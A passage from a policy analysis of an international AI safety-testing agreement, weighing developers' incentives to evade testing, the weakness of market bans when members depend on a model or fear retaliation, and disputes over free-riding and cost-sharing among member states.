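The $50 million also leaves out the time saved by skipping the tests, which may be the largest saving. If testing delays the release by six weeks and the developer loses all its sales in those weeks, the delay costs it another $162 million. Avoiding the tests is then worth $212 million, and the break-even probability rises to about 15%. Some customers would only postpone their purchases, so 15% is probably too high, but developers clearly have more reason to evade a slow test than an expensive one. Counting profits instead of sales also raises the break-even probability, from the original 3.6% to about 7% if half the revenue would be profit.

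Detecting a model on open sale should be the easy part, since its developer has to tell customers it exists. The developer could still disguise a new model as a minor update, or understate the computing power used to train it. Members would need data-centre records or an insider to discover either deception.

### What breaks the calculation

Exclusion from member states' markets does not deter a developer that has few sales there to lose. A developer that publishes its model's weights may earn only $40 million from that model in member states, which is less than it saves by avoiding the tests. Even certain exclusion would not deter it, and people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. Large companies that give models away usually sell other things too, so members could threaten some of those sales. That threat would do little to deter a start-up with no other products or a developer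 paid by its government.

Members' dependence on the model also weakens the threat to ban it. Suppose that a member's hospitals and businesses would lose $40 million a year without the model, while the tests are worth only $5 million a year to that member. Its government would prefer that the other 19 enforce the ban without it. If all 20 reason this way, the developer might expect only a 2% chance that they carry out the threat, which is too low to deter it even on the most favourable figures.

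The usual solution is to give existing customers time to leave, but that reduces the penalty. If a ban covers only new contracts, and these make up a third of sales, the revenue at risk falls to $467 million and the break-even probability rises to about 11%. It is better to require hospitals, banks and power companies to keep a second supplier they could switch to. The secretariat could also apply the ban automatically, so that a minister who wanted an exception would have to ask the other members publicly.

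A supplier's government can use members' dependence on that supplier against them by cutting off access. The temporary American export restrictions of June 2026 cut off foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, although none of them had broken a rule. A country that had just excluded one American model might reasonably worry about losing access to the others.

Retaliation need not involve AI. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large digital companies, most of them American. Canada announced within days that it would withdraw the tax, and the talks resumed. In a more ambiguous case, Chinese detentions of Panamanian ships rose sharply in 2026, after Panama had cancelled a Hong Kong company's port operations. China denied retaliating and said the ships had been involved in accidents with fishing boats, according to The Maritime Executive.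 Port inspections may be a safety measure, but a government can also use them to retaliate, and so could the members of an AI agreement.

A ban by all 18 non-host members would be harder to punish than a ban by one. They could promise in advance to treat retaliation against any of them as a dispute with all. But some of them would be military allies of the retaliating host, and the members might break the promise under a serious tariff threat. A ban is therefore a good remedy against a developer that moves to a small haven, particularly if both host states support it, but a weak one against a host state that protects its own companies.

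### States shut out of the technology

Some of the 14 would dispute the assumption made so far that any member contributing little is a potential free-rider. If a factory puts a filter on its chimney, people living next door are not free-riding when they breathe cleaner air. A country whose companies cannot obtain the newest cyber model may still suffer an attack from someone who can. Its government could fairly say that testing reduces a risk that others created, mostly for their own profit.

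Developing countries have made a related case at the WTO. Third World Resurgence, a magazine that takes their side, says they refuted the American arguments for graduation, especially in a February 2019 submission from China, India and others. The submission stressed the remaining gaps in income per person. The American criteria gave more weight to the size of a country's trade and its membership of rich or powerful groups, and although both measures are reasonable, each suits the countries that prefer it.

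Zeckhauser describes the same difficulty with four farmers who share a pasture. If each owns four sheep and the grass can feed only 12, each can give up one. If one has three ordinary sheep and another has an elephant, each proposes a principle that would make somebody else cut. The AI budget would produce similar arguments. If the host states' developers earned 90% of the members' AI revenue, sharing the $200 million by revenue would cost each host $90 million. If the 14 non-testing members had 60% of the population, sharing it by population would cost them $120 million between them. Sharing it by income is a tolerable compromise, but members will argue over any formula.

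Belfield acknowledges that a chip club could face the main criticism of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that it unfairly divides states into those allowed to have a dangerous capability and those that are not. The treaty at least promised states without nuclear weapons help with peaceful nuclear technology, but India still refused to join, partly because it considered the division unjust.

An AI agreement should make a similar exchange explicit. Members that refuse to shelter developers from testing give up investment and jobs. In return, they should have the right to see the test results, vote on the rules, and buy tested models on the same terms as a host state's closest allies. If a host can still cut them off whenever it likes, these members can reasonably reject the accusation of free-riding. But that does not excuse a government that takes a developer's money to shelter it from testing,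 because the resulting risk also falls on other countries that were shut out of the technology.
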